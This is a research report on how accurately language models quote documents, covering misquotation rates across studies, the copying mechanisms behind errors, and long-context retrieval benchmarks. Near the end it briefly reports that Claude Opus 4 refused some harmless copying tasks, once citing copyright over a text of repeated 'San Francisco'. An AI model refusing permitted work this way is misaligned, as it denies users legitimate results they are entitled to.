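The study by the EBU and the BBC covers a messier task, in which an assistant searches the web, picks its own sources and quotes from them. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the 22 broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT then ran GPT-4o, and Gemini ran Gemini 2.5 Flash. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers, 1,053 of which contained direct quotes. They judged whether the quoted words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker.

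The 12% with significant problems comes to 128 answers. Copilot had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by ChatGPT and Perplexity at 11% each and Gemini at 20%. Evaluators reserved "significant" for problems that would materially affect the accuracy of the quotes. They recorded lesser problems in another 291 answers, so about 40% of the answers with quotes had something wrong with them, and 55% were clean. (The evaluators could not decide about the rest.)

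Gemini's 20% may be partly due to its sourcing. Of all its answers, 72% had significant sourcing problems, and a journalist cannot easily confirm a quotation when the answer links to the wrong page or to none. Evaluators chose "don't know" for 10% of Gemini's answers with quotes, compared with 3% for the other three assistants combined.

In an earlier BBC study, which used answers from December 2024, 13% of the quotes that the assistants took from BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article, Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab. The later study's 12% does not show a decline, because it is a share of answers rather than quotes. The later study may still be the broadcasters' most recent, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026.

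### Why the rates differ so much

The misquotation rates in these studies range from almost zero to one answer in eight, and much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.6% of its quotations from the guidelines, or 25 quotations across 222 answers. If no two of them fell in the same answer, 11% of its answers contained a failed quotation. That is close to the EBU's 12%, even though the EBU counted only serious problems and GPT-5.4 plainly quoted better than the news assistants. Similarly, if 13% of quotes are wrong and an answer contains three of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 34%.

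The matching rule can change a rate even more. GPT-5.4, the only model in both the guideline study and the veterinary audit, had exact-match rates of 94.3% in the first and 80.2% in the second. When both checks allow formatting differences and ellipses, the rates are 97.4% and 96.5%. Nearly all of the apparent gap comes from GPT-5.4's constant use of ellipses in the long veterinary answers. In the short guideline answers, no quotation needed the ellipsis rule to pass.

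*TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of whether models' answers comply with professional codes of ethics, also shows that the misquotation rate depends on how strictly quotations are checked. A judging model had to quote the part of an answer that broke a rule. Of its 1,343 quoted fragments, 62.3% passed a strict verbatim test. Another 288 failed only because the judge had left out the symbols that mark bold type, headings and lists, and 133 had been shortened or reordered. The remaining 85 did not occur in the answer at all. The judge's misquotation rate was therefore 38% under the strict test, but 6% if only the fragments missing from the answer are counted. The 6% figure is the relevant one for invented quotations, but it excludes the reordered fragments, which are altered quotations if nothing marks the change.

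Access to the text presumably matters too. The models in the guideline and veterinary studies had the source in their context window, whereas a news assistant may have seen only a snippet of the article it links to. The journalists also counted it as an error when the assistant named the wrong speaker. Neither string-matching program could detect that error if the quoted words were on the cited lines or in the cited section.

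The effect of a model's age is harder to separate from other factors. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 91.0% in the veterinary audit under the relaxed rule, and its two successors reached 98.8% and 99.2% on the guidelines. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.6% on the veterinary articles, and Claude Opus 5 scored 100.0% on the guidelines. GPT-5.4's rate differed by less than a point between the two tests, which suggests that the newer models scored higher because they copy better and not because the guidelines were easier, though a single model is thin evidence. The EBU's results come from free products in 2025, and according to its report some of the assistants had already changed by October of that year. The results are therefore a poor guide to how accurately a strong current model quotes a document it has in full.

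### Contracts, filings and interviews

Evidence on other kinds of document is patchier, and much of it concerns small models. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three models with four to eight billion parameters to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific papers, computer code and random strings. An output counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly. The models typically erred by replacing a word in the middle of the passage with a plausible alternative, or by copying correctly but failing to stop where the passage ended.

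Their software for controlling the copying raised the average exact-match rate by about 35% in relative terms. Since an average can't exceed 100%, the unaided models must have averaged 74% or less, so at least a quarter of their outputs were wrong by this standard. However, the figure covers all four tasks. Exact matching also fails a model that returns the right clause followed by the first words of the next one, even though every word of that quotation is genuine and it would pass a substring test.

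*Show Your Work* (2026) tests small open models on 90 annual and quarterly reports from 45 large American companies. The evidence for an answer passes only if the answer cites a page that the model saw, quotes it verbatim, and includes the requested figure in the quotation. The accuracy score is the share of the 875 answerable questions that a model answers correctly with passing evidence. The score suits an analyst, who needs both the figure and the proof, but a wrong number lowers it just as a misquotation does, so the share of questions a model fails is not its misquotation rate.

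Findings on how accurately models quote interview transcripts conflict sharply. Researchers who analyse interviews attach short labels, called codes, to passages and then quote the passages as evidence. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), GPT-4o did this with a supplied knowledge base, and 68 of its excerpts, or 27%, were interpretive summaries instead of direct quotes. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), a model produced 273 codes, each with a quotation. The author traced a sample of 21 quotations to the transcripts and found that all were verbatim. The paper contrasts this with work by Jowsey and colleagues, who had implied that all the quotes they got from a model were fabricated.

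Differences in procedure probably explain part of the disagreement, as the second study argues, and differences between the models may explain some of it too. But 21 correct quotations is a small sample. A model that misquoted one time in ten would still quote all 21 passages correctly about 11% of the time.

### From a rate to a document

Someone who signs a memo needs to know whether that memo contains a false quotation, and a rate per quotation can make the danger look smaller than it is. If each quotation passes with probability p and the failures are independent, then for a memo with n quotations:

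chance of at least one failure = 1 − pⁿ

At GPT-5.4's 97.4% success rate, the chance of at least one failure in 60 quotations is 1 − 0.974⁶⁰, or about 79%. The expected number of failures is 60 × 0.026, or about 1.6. Sixty quotations is close to GPT-5.4's average of 52 excerpts per answer in the audit by Kartáč and colleagues. The following table applies the formula to other rates from the guideline study.

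| Verbatim compliance | Expected failures in 60 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 69.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 18.6 | almost 100% |
| 94.5% (GPT-5.4 mini) | 3.3 | 97% |
| 97.4% (GPT-5.4) | 1.6 | 79% |
| 99.1% (GPT-5 mini) | 0.5 | 42% |
| 99.7% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.2 | 17% |

Failures are unlikely to be fully independent. A badly converted table or a confusing section could spoil several quotations in one memo and leave the next memo unaffected. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 60 quotations fell into twelve groups of five, and all five in a group passed or failed together. If each group had a 97.4% chance of passing, the chance of any failure in the memo would drop to about 27%, but a memo with one failure would have at least five. The average number of bad quotations per memo would be the same as if failures were independent.

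In the veterinary audit, 0.7% of GPT-5.4's excerpts were wholly or partly invented. At that rate, again assuming independence, a memo with 60 quotations would have about a 34% chance of containing at least one such excerpt. Most of the other failures would be rewordings, some of them harmless.

A perfect score needs a different calculation, because the formula gives zero risk at 100%. Claude Opus 5 passed on all 1,065 quotations. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of no failures would be (1 − f)¹⁰⁶⁵. The largest f that keeps this chance at 5% or above is approximately 3/1,065, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is an example of the rule of three, under which 3/n is an approximate upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the failure rate after n trials without a failure.

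For Claude Opus 5 the limit is 0.28%, or one failure in 355 quotations. This rules out a rate like GPT-5.4's under the same conditions, but a model failing at that limit would still put at least one bad quotation in 16% of memos with 60 quotations. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, which passed all 682 trials, the limit is 0.44%, which corresponds to 23% of such memos. These limits don't cover longer passages, scanned files or questions that the document doesn't answer, because the trials included few or none of these.

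Zhang and colleagues' own repeat runs support this. They ran the whole test three times and based their main results on the first run. In the third, 98.6% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a citation, but only 98.5% had one that passed the verbatim check, so at least one quotation had failed. With the prompt that asked for fuller support, the two figures were 98.1% and 97.2% of 667 claims, which means six claims had citations but no quotation that passed. These are still very good results, but a reader would expect better from a model listed at 100.0%.

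A model would need a compliance rate of about 99.91% before someone could send the memo unchecked with only a 5% chance of any failure in its 60 quotations. Demonstrating that rate would take some 3,500 consecutive passes on documents like the one quoted, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5 had. Using a program to compare the 60 quotations with the source is far less work.

Asking another model to look up quotations is a weaker safeguard than a string search. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models judged whether the cited page of a legal authority supported the passage that cited it. Among the bad citations that GPT-5 accepted in the hard cases, 92% of those with a verbatim quotation quoted words that were not on the cited page. A string search would have caught these. The 92% is not GPT-5's error rate, because it counts only citations the model wrongly accepted.

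## How a model copies text and why it slips into paraphrase

Researchers understand part of how a model copies from a document in its context window, mostly from studies of small models. The mechanism helps explain why a model that fails to quote a passage exactly more often rewords it than invents one.

### How a model finds the next word

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, which represents what it has computed about that token so far. Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head assigns a weight to each earlier token and adds information from the most heavily weighted ones to the current token. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next.

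Suppose a model is copying the invented guideline sentence "Older patients should not take both drugs" and has just written "patients". While the model was processing the guideline, an attention head in an early layer marked each token with the identity of the token before it, so "should" carries a mark for "patients". A head in a later layer now gives a large weight to tokens with that mark, which raises the score of "should" as the next token. Once the model has written "should", the same steps lead to "not".

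Researchers call the later head an induction head. Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues showed that these heads appear abruptly early in training, and that removing them eliminates most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts this history and describes an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of how much they contributed to copying, weakest first. Copying declined almost steadily from the first removals, which suggests that many heads contribute a little.

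Models have few strong induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models a random sequence twice. For each token in the second copy, it measured how strongly each head attended to the token that came after its match in the first copy. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 heads that scored above the chosen threshold.

### Copying the string and copying the meaning

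An induction head of this kind copies one token at a time and needs no information about meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models also have heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. The paper calls these concept induction heads, and the original kind token induction heads.

To find the concept heads, the researchers built prompts from random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, the same random tokens appeared again, so the natural continuation was "waxwing". They then made a corrupted version by replacing everything before the line break, which left nothing to copy. Finally, they took the output of a single head at the last random token of the intact prompt and transplanted it into the corrupted one. If c₂ is the second token of the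 word, here "ax", the head's score is:

concept copying score = average of [P(c₂ with the transplant) − P(c₂ without it)]

The average covers 1,024 names and other terms. The researchers measured the second token because a head that makes it more likely one step early is probably carrying the whole word. For token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. Few heads scored highly on both measures.

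The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend mostly to "window". Its concept heads attend to "ane", because models tend to store the meaning of a word at its last token. The researchers also took the concept heads' output from a prompt translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted it into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the concept heads' output seems to be largely independent of wording.

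The researchers then disabled heads by replacing their output with its average over 1,024 random documents. Each model had to continue a list of ten words with a copy, a translation, a synonym or an antonym. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but not at exact copying. Disabling the token heads severely impaired its copying of nonsense, but it could still do tasks that depend on meaning. It could still copy ordinary English words with either set of heads disabled, since the other set can also copy them.

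Tests with whole sentences showed a difference that tests with lists of single words had not. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-2-7b to copy a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*, in which the narrator has reread, "not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The intact model copied it exactly. With 32 of its 1,024 attention heads disabled, the model changed "comments to" to "comments on", moved a phrase and left out the mention of pleasure. OLMo-2-7b, treated in the same way, wrote that the narrator had reread the poet's lines instead of his own comments. Llama-3-8b rewrote a piece of code in a different form that did the same job. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury leaves a reader with the meaning of a word but not its letters, as when one patient read "canary" as "parrot".

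These outputs closely resemble the paraphrases that deployed models put in quotation marks, which suggests that when the token route is weak at some point in a passage, the concept route may supply a synonym. But researchers damaged the token route in this experiment, so the results don't show that a weak token route causes misquotation in an intact model. The paraphrases are also only a handful of examples, with no measure of how often they occur.

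The study covered four models with seven to eight billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The division between token heads and concept heads varied even among these. In Pythia, disabling the token heads also damaged translation and synonyms, perhaps because it had trained on far less text than the others. In OLMo, disabling the concept heads harmed the copying of nonsense. Larger models may separate the routes more cleanly, or have enough spare token heads that the exact route rarely fails. None of the four had been further trained as an assistant, so the study also does not show how that training changes the balance between the routes.

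### Repeated phrases and close competitors

Matching recent words to the source works only if those words appear there once. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a model tracks its position in the copy and fetches the token at the same position in the source. This would work for any text, but it is harder to learn because the distance between a token and its copy depends on the length of the passage.

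Researchers tested copying with strings made from two kinds of token. They repeated a block of four to ten tokens until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then flipped some tokens at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all copied less accurately when more of the blocks remained identical. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Copying Under Repetition* that leading models copied random letters almost perfectly but often overran or stopped early on long runs of one letter. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, reports a trial in which Qwen3.5 answered a string of 300 identical characters with 79,984.

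The effect of repetition has been measured, but Wen and colleagues' explanation, that models mix position and matching, is a conjecture about the large models. The supporting evidence comes from a small model they trained themselves. In one failed copy, that model's final layer attended to the correct token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby.

Technical documents are much less repetitive than these strings, but they do reuse phrases. Suppose one clause of a contract says "The Supplier shall notify the Customer in writing within five days" of a delay, and another uses the same first nine words but gives thirty days for a price change. After "within", the recent words match both clauses, so the model has to use earlier context to choose the right number. If it chooses the wrong one, it misquotes the deadline. This is an inference from the string tests, which did not include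 contracts.

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues measured how close such choices are. Their source margin is the score of the correct next token minus the highest score of any other token:

margin = score(source token) − highest score(other tokens)

In Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens had a large positive margin, while errors mostly had margins near zero. A model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" because the margin fell just below zero there, but it copied the characters on either side correctly. In another case, a model asked to extract a whole laboratory procedure from a scientific article stopped after the first sentence because ending the quotation scored slightly higher than continuing it. That quotation would pass a substring test even though it left out the control condition.

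Random sampling is another possible source of error. Many systems choose the next token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so a token that is almost as probable as the correct one sometimes replaces it. But the errors remained when Zhang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

### Numbers, and training for other goals

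Long numbers are also difficult to copy. Software often splits them into several tokens, and neighbouring digits don't help identify a wrong one, whereas grammar and meaning limit which words could fill a gap in a sentence. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked eleven open models to copy decimals such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 into code. About 41% of runs with 100 numbers were perfect, but none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers were.

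Those failures had several causes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of splitting numbers into tokens. In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers, the output contained none of the numbers, and the best runs with 500 stopped at around 270, possibly because they reached a limit on output length. Unfamiliar text isn't necessarily hard to copy either, since Guo and colleagues got nearly perfect results on random letters. A random string may even be easy for an induction head to copy, because a few characters are enough to identify the place. In a technical report, a long table of similar figures is probably a greater risk than a single unusual dose.

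Training may also matter. Haque and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for helpful, concise answers could encourage them to summarise or restructure text that they should copy. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Researchers have, however, measured how extra training affects copying. In *When Copying Is Hard*, three small models reproduced an average of 51.9% of passages exactly before it and 91.3% after. On contracts, the figure rose from 13.7% to 95.0%.

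Much of that gain may have come from learning where a clause should end and how to format the answer. The contract test is unusually strict about both. DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced only 56.0% of the contract passages exactly, but 99.2% of its quotations passed in the guideline study, where it could choose its own passages. Training also has limits, since Qwen3-8B still failed after Wen and colleagues trained it to copy repetitive strings.

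### When training memory disagrees with the document

A model can also miscopy a passage because it has learned to expect different words. The simplest case is a spelling mistake in the source. Claude changed "fine-turning" to "fine-tuning" in an extracted quotation, replacing the misspelling with the term that would appear in almost any other document.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this habit called Resisting Correction. A prompt tells the model to repeat a sentence and gives examples of exact repetition. The sentence it has to repeat contains something unusual, such as a typing error or a famous quotation with one word changed. One source sentence has "prios" where a reader would expect "priors", and the test compares the probabilities the model gives to the two spellings. Among the models of that time, larger ones chose the expected word more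 often than smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning stronger expectations from training and relying less on the prompt.

The trend may not apply to current models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) proposes that medium-sized models are good enough to predict the usual wording, while larger ones can also ignore it and follow the instruction. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) ran the test on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and found that all three did better with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it on Memo Trap, a related test that asks for a new ending to a famous quotation and does not involve copying a supplied text.

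Warning a model not to correct errors helps, at least when it transcribes an image of a page. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested this on two small models. Telling them that a page might contain errors they must not correct reduced the additional mistakes caused by misspelt and scrambled words by roughly 30–50%. However, one model's word error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

Copying errors matter more when the model remembers a different version of the whole document. Suppose the previous edition of a safety standard required an inspection every 30 days, and the edition supplied to the model requires one every 14. The supplied text and the model's memory match until the number, where the induction heads raise the score of "14" and memory raises the score of "30". If the model writes "30", it quotes a withdrawn rule as current, with all the surrounding words correct. People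 also often consult a new edition specifically for the amended words.

Models retain long passages in slightly varying forms. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14.3% chance of continuing it exactly. When it always chose the most likely token, it produced a slightly different continuation, which had a probability of 14.8%. Cooper (2026), *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives an example of Llama 3.1 70B reproducing a Harry Potter book with small differences from the reference copy. One is a switch between "Mum" and "Mom", a kind of difference found between British and American editions.

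Legal and religious texts are common among the passages that models remember after seeing them only a few times. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) conjectures that models retain the small differences between versions of such texts. If so, a model could remember several editions of a standard. These experiments don't measure how often memory overrides a document in the context window, because they supplied only the opening of a text or no source text.

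Resisting Correction is the closest direct test, but it uses single sentences. A more informative experiment would give current models a long, well-known technical standard with a few words changed, and count how often their quotations restored the original words. No published test seems to do this. Ordinary quotation tests can't replace it, because memory helps the model copy when the supplied document matches the version it was trained on.

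### How small errors add up

The chance that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the chances of its individual tokens, where each chance assumes that the model has copied everything before it correctly:

P(exact) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model has the same chance p of copying each token correctly, its chance of copying all n tokens correctly is pⁿ. At 99.9% per token, it copies a 40-token quotation without error about 96% of the time (0.999⁴⁰) and a 400-token quotation only about 67% of the time.

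| Chance of copying each token correctly | 40 tokens | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 99% | 96% |

The product is exact, but the assumption of equal, independent chances is not realistic. Errors concentrate on a few difficult tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore divides a text of n tokens into k key tokens, with error rate e₁, and the rest, with a much lower rate e₂:

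P(exact) ≈ (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Its follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), puts the key tokens at 5–10% of a text. Both papers argue that long outputs are safer than the simple formula implies. Whether this holds for quotations depends on how k grows with length. Suppose 20 of a quotation's 400 tokens each carry a 2% risk and the others carry none. The average risk is still 0.1% per token, and the chance of an exact copy is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, as before. If key tokens make up a fixed share of the text, that chance still falls exponentially with length. Concentrating the risk in a few tokens mainly changes which quotations fail. A short passage with an amended deadline may be less safe than a long passage of plain prose.

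Errors also cause further errors. The model's own output becomes part of the text it continues, so after a wrong word the recent context no longer matches the source. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Amit and colleagues on long generated answers, in which the share of correct later items fell to about 50% once 15% of the earlier ones were wrong. A failed quotation may therefore contain several errors, but this doesn't affect the chance of a perfect quotation, since the first error already rules that out.

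A model can also lose its place in the text it is copying. Kutomanov analysed answers in which GPT-4o mini had to copy random words while replacing certain ones according to rules. Sometimes the model replaced a word it should have kept with another word from the source. Of these errors, 99% were in lines where the model had changed more than half of the words it should have kept. The errors therefore came in clusters, where the model had skipped or repeated text.

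Finally, the error rate itself can rise with the length of the output. *LongProc* (2025) found this in most of its tests of long, step-by-step answers, and Haque and colleagues found it with their decimals. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and reversing lists. The formula pⁿ fitted poorly. They propose that small errors in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold, so accuracy stays near 100% at first and then drops. Their equation has one parameter, r, for the noise per token and another for the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When that number is two, the equation reduces to:

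accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. If r is chosen to give 96% accuracy at a length of 40, accuracy falls to about 3% at 400, compared with 67% under the simple formula. Ordinary prose is much less repetitive than these tasks, so there is no reason to expect quotations to deteriorate that fast. Still, the comparison shows that high accuracy on short passages is weak evidence of high accuracy on long ones.

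GPT-5.4 quoted the guidelines successfully 97.4% of the time. If its quotations averaged 40 tokens, that rate implies about 99.93% accuracy per token, and the simple formula predicts that 77% of 400-token quotations would succeed. The true figure could be higher if long passages contain few difficult words, or lower if the error rate rises as a quotation gets longer. The quotations in the guideline study were too short to show whether either happens.

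## How the length of the source affects quotation

The models in the guideline study read about four sections at a time, so their near-perfect scores apply to fairly short inputs. Many people give a model the whole document instead. English prose takes roughly five tokens for every four words, so a 200,000-token document has about 160,000 words, or 320 pages at 500 words each. Several models now accept a million tokens, or about 1,600 pages.

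A longer source could make it harder for a model to find the relevant passages, tell similar ones apart, and copy the right one exactly. In the contract where the supplier must give notice of a delay within five days and of a price change within thirty, the two notice clauses are otherwise almost identical and are among hundreds of others. If a model asked to quote the delay deadline finds the notice clauses 95% of the time, then picks the right one 95% of the time, and copies its choice without errors 98% of the time, the chance of a correct quotation is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 88%. A string search would flag the 2% of quotations with copying errors but pass the remaining 10%, which are exact copies of the wrong clause.

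### Finding the passage

Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, gave models a whole novel and an extract from published criticism with one quotation removed. They asked the models to supply the missing quotation, using at most five consecutive sentences from the novel. The seven novels, including *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, ranged from about 45,000 to 125,000 tokens. Each of the 292 examples included up to four of the critic's sentences on either side of the gap.

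One of the researchers, who had read the novels, tried 40 of the examples using a searchable copy of each book. The table gives results for the prompt that asked models to explain their choice first. The last column compares the average length of the answers with that of the missing quotations.

| Reader | Correct, all 292 (%) | Correct, the 40 (%) | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 62.5 | 3.0 |
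| GPT-4.1 | 51.0 | 47.5 | 4.8 |
| o3 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37.0 | 32.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.1 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 22.5 | 3.6 |
| Human expert | – | 55.0 | 2.1 |

Gemini got 25 answers right and the human expert got 22, a difference too small to mean much. (The human score is 50% in the paper's abstract but 55% in its text and results table.) The expert took about 12 minutes per example and Gemini about 45 seconds. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

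On average, every model's answers were much longer than the missing quotations. Thai and Iyyer don't count how many answers broke the five-sentence limit, and readers can't work this out from the length ratios, because a permitted answer of five sentences could have a ratio of about five if the missing quotation is one sentence. The scoring software doesn't penalise long answers. It compares the shorter of the answer and the missing quotation with the best-matching stretch of the longer one and accepts a similarity of 90%, so it marks a long answer as correct if it contains the quotation.

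The software also checked whether each answer came from the novel, with a threshold of 95%, but the paper doesn't report how many answers failed, so it gives no rate of fabricated quotations. The check would also have missed small alterations.

The examples of failure are the most useful evidence. In one, a critic calls Roger Chillingworth, the villain of *The Scarlet Letter*, a figure from melodrama. The missing quotation describes the moment he recognises Hester Prynne, when "a writhing horror twisted itself across his features". Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a calmer description of his lined face and uneven shoulders. That passage is also in the novel, so an exact copy would pass any string search despite being the wrong evidence for the critic's claim. Other errors are more debatable. For an extract about *Frankenstein*, Gemini and the human expert chose the same wrong passage,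 which fits the critic's point reasonably well.

Since all the novels are famous, models may have remembered some of the answers. Thai and Iyyer labelled the examples that GPT-4 could at least partly answer without the book, but did not automatically exclude them. They also didn't vary the length of the source, so their results show how well models find a passage in a long text but not how much the length matters.

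Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested the effect of input length alone. The researchers inserted a sentence into collections of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. They kept the sentence and question the same and varied the amount of surrounding text. Across 18 models, accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the sentence. The sentence's position made no notable difference. GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers were right, so the experiment did not test exact wording. As The Decoder noted, Chroma sells a database for retrieval, so it benefits from evidence that models handle long inputs badly.

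Thai and Iyyer's results also suggest that the wording of the request matters. In 39 of their examples, the critic discusses the quotation's language closely, often repeating some of its words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 79.5% of those quotations. So someone who wants a clause from a long contract would probably do better to use the contract's own terms than to describe the clause loosely.

Another way to test whether a model can find relevant passages is to ask where they are. In *L-CiteEval*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split sources of 8K to 48K tokens into numbered chunks and asked models to cite the chunks that supported each statement. A program then estimated whether the cited chunks supported the statement. These scores don't measure whether the model can reproduce the wording.

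One version of L-CiteEval kept the questions and relevant passages the same and added other material to bring the source to 8K, 16K or 32K tokens. On questions that needed several documents, the citation score of Llama 3.1 8B fell by about ten points between 8K and 32K. The score of the larger Llama 3.1 70B fell only a little, and GPT-4o's hardly fell at all. However, the added material was easy to tell from the relevant passages, because the researchers had removed anything that shared more than five names or similar items with them. Relevant passages would be harder to pick out in a real contract, where nearly every clause mentions the same parties.

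L-CiteEval also found that a model can produce the right words without correctly citing where they appear. When asked for a fact hidden in a long text, Qwen2-57B scored 94.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the expected answer, but only 15.8 for its citations. If a model did this with quotations, it would quote the words accurately but give the wrong page or section number.

### Telling similar passages apart

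Chroma added sentences to the text that almost answered the question. The target sentence gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, and the added ones gave, for example, the best tip from a college professor or the worst advice from the classmate. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy and adding four lowered it further, with a stronger effect in longer texts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they could not find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A model that behaved like the GPT models when quoting a contract would copy real text from the wrong clause.

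OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests the same ability with longer passages. The model reads a long conversation that contains several similar requests, each followed by a different answer, and must reproduce one of those answers, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject. Software scores how closely the model's text matches the correct passage, and the published result is the average score, which Aigazine calls the "mean match ratio".

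The table gives scores on the version with eight similar passages. The GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scores are from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The GPT-5.4 and Gemini scores are from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and the Claude scores are from All Things How.

| Model | Shorter test (%) | Longer test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) |
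| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6 (512K–1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 (256K) | 78.3 (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 (256K) | 32.2 (1M) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5 (1M) |

Comparisons between companies are rough because the lengths differ and OpenAI gives each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI's announcement also lists no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models. Even so, OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra. But newer models are not always better at this. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as its predecessor at 1 million tokens, although it did better on programming tests.

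An average similarity is hard to turn into a rate of correct quotations. Suppose a model reproduces the right passage perfectly in a share p of cases and a wrong passage perfectly in the rest. If a wrong passage has an average similarity of w to the right one, then:

score = p + (1 − p) × w

If w is 0.3, a model that picks at random from eight passages and copies perfectly scores 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.3, or about 39%. On that assumption, GPT-5.4's 36.6% is no better than guessing, and GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% means it returns the wrong passage about once in nineteen tries. But a model could also get the same 96.3% average by always choosing the right passage and altering a few words in every one, so that none of its quotations were exact.

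Even with a score of 100.0%, some quotations could be altered, because the score could have been rounded up from as low as 99.95%. One wrong word in a 300-word passage lowers that passage's score by about a third of a percentage point, so at worst about 15% of such passages could contain a wrong word. Errors that frequent are unlikely, and this result is still the best evidence here that a current model can pick out one of several similar passages in a text of 400 to 800 pages and reproduce it almost exactly.

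MRCR only partly resembles contract work. A lawyer would ask for the notice clause about delays, which gives the model more information than asking for the third notice clause, as MRCR would. But contract clauses can be much more alike than the poems in MRCR. If the clauses in a test were twenty words long and differed by only one word, a model that always returned the wrong clause would score 95% on a word-by-word measure. A test for contracts should instead measure how often the model returns the right clause.

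### Reproducing the passage

To test copying itself, Chroma asked models to reproduce a text exactly. Each text repeated one word, such as "apple", with a single different word, such as "apples", somewhere in it. The texts ranged from 25 to 10,000 words and used seven word pairs. Chroma scored the outputs by edit distance.

Chroma asked models to copy a text made of one word or phrase repeated many times, with a single odd word among the repetitions. Every model copied less accurately as the text grew, and some kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. Models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning. At around 500 to 750 words, Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the text. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying "golden" and wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Claude Opus 4 refused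 2.89% of the tasks, in one case because it might be reproducing copyrighted material, though the text was only "San Francisco" repeated with one "sf". Chroma left refusals out of the scores.

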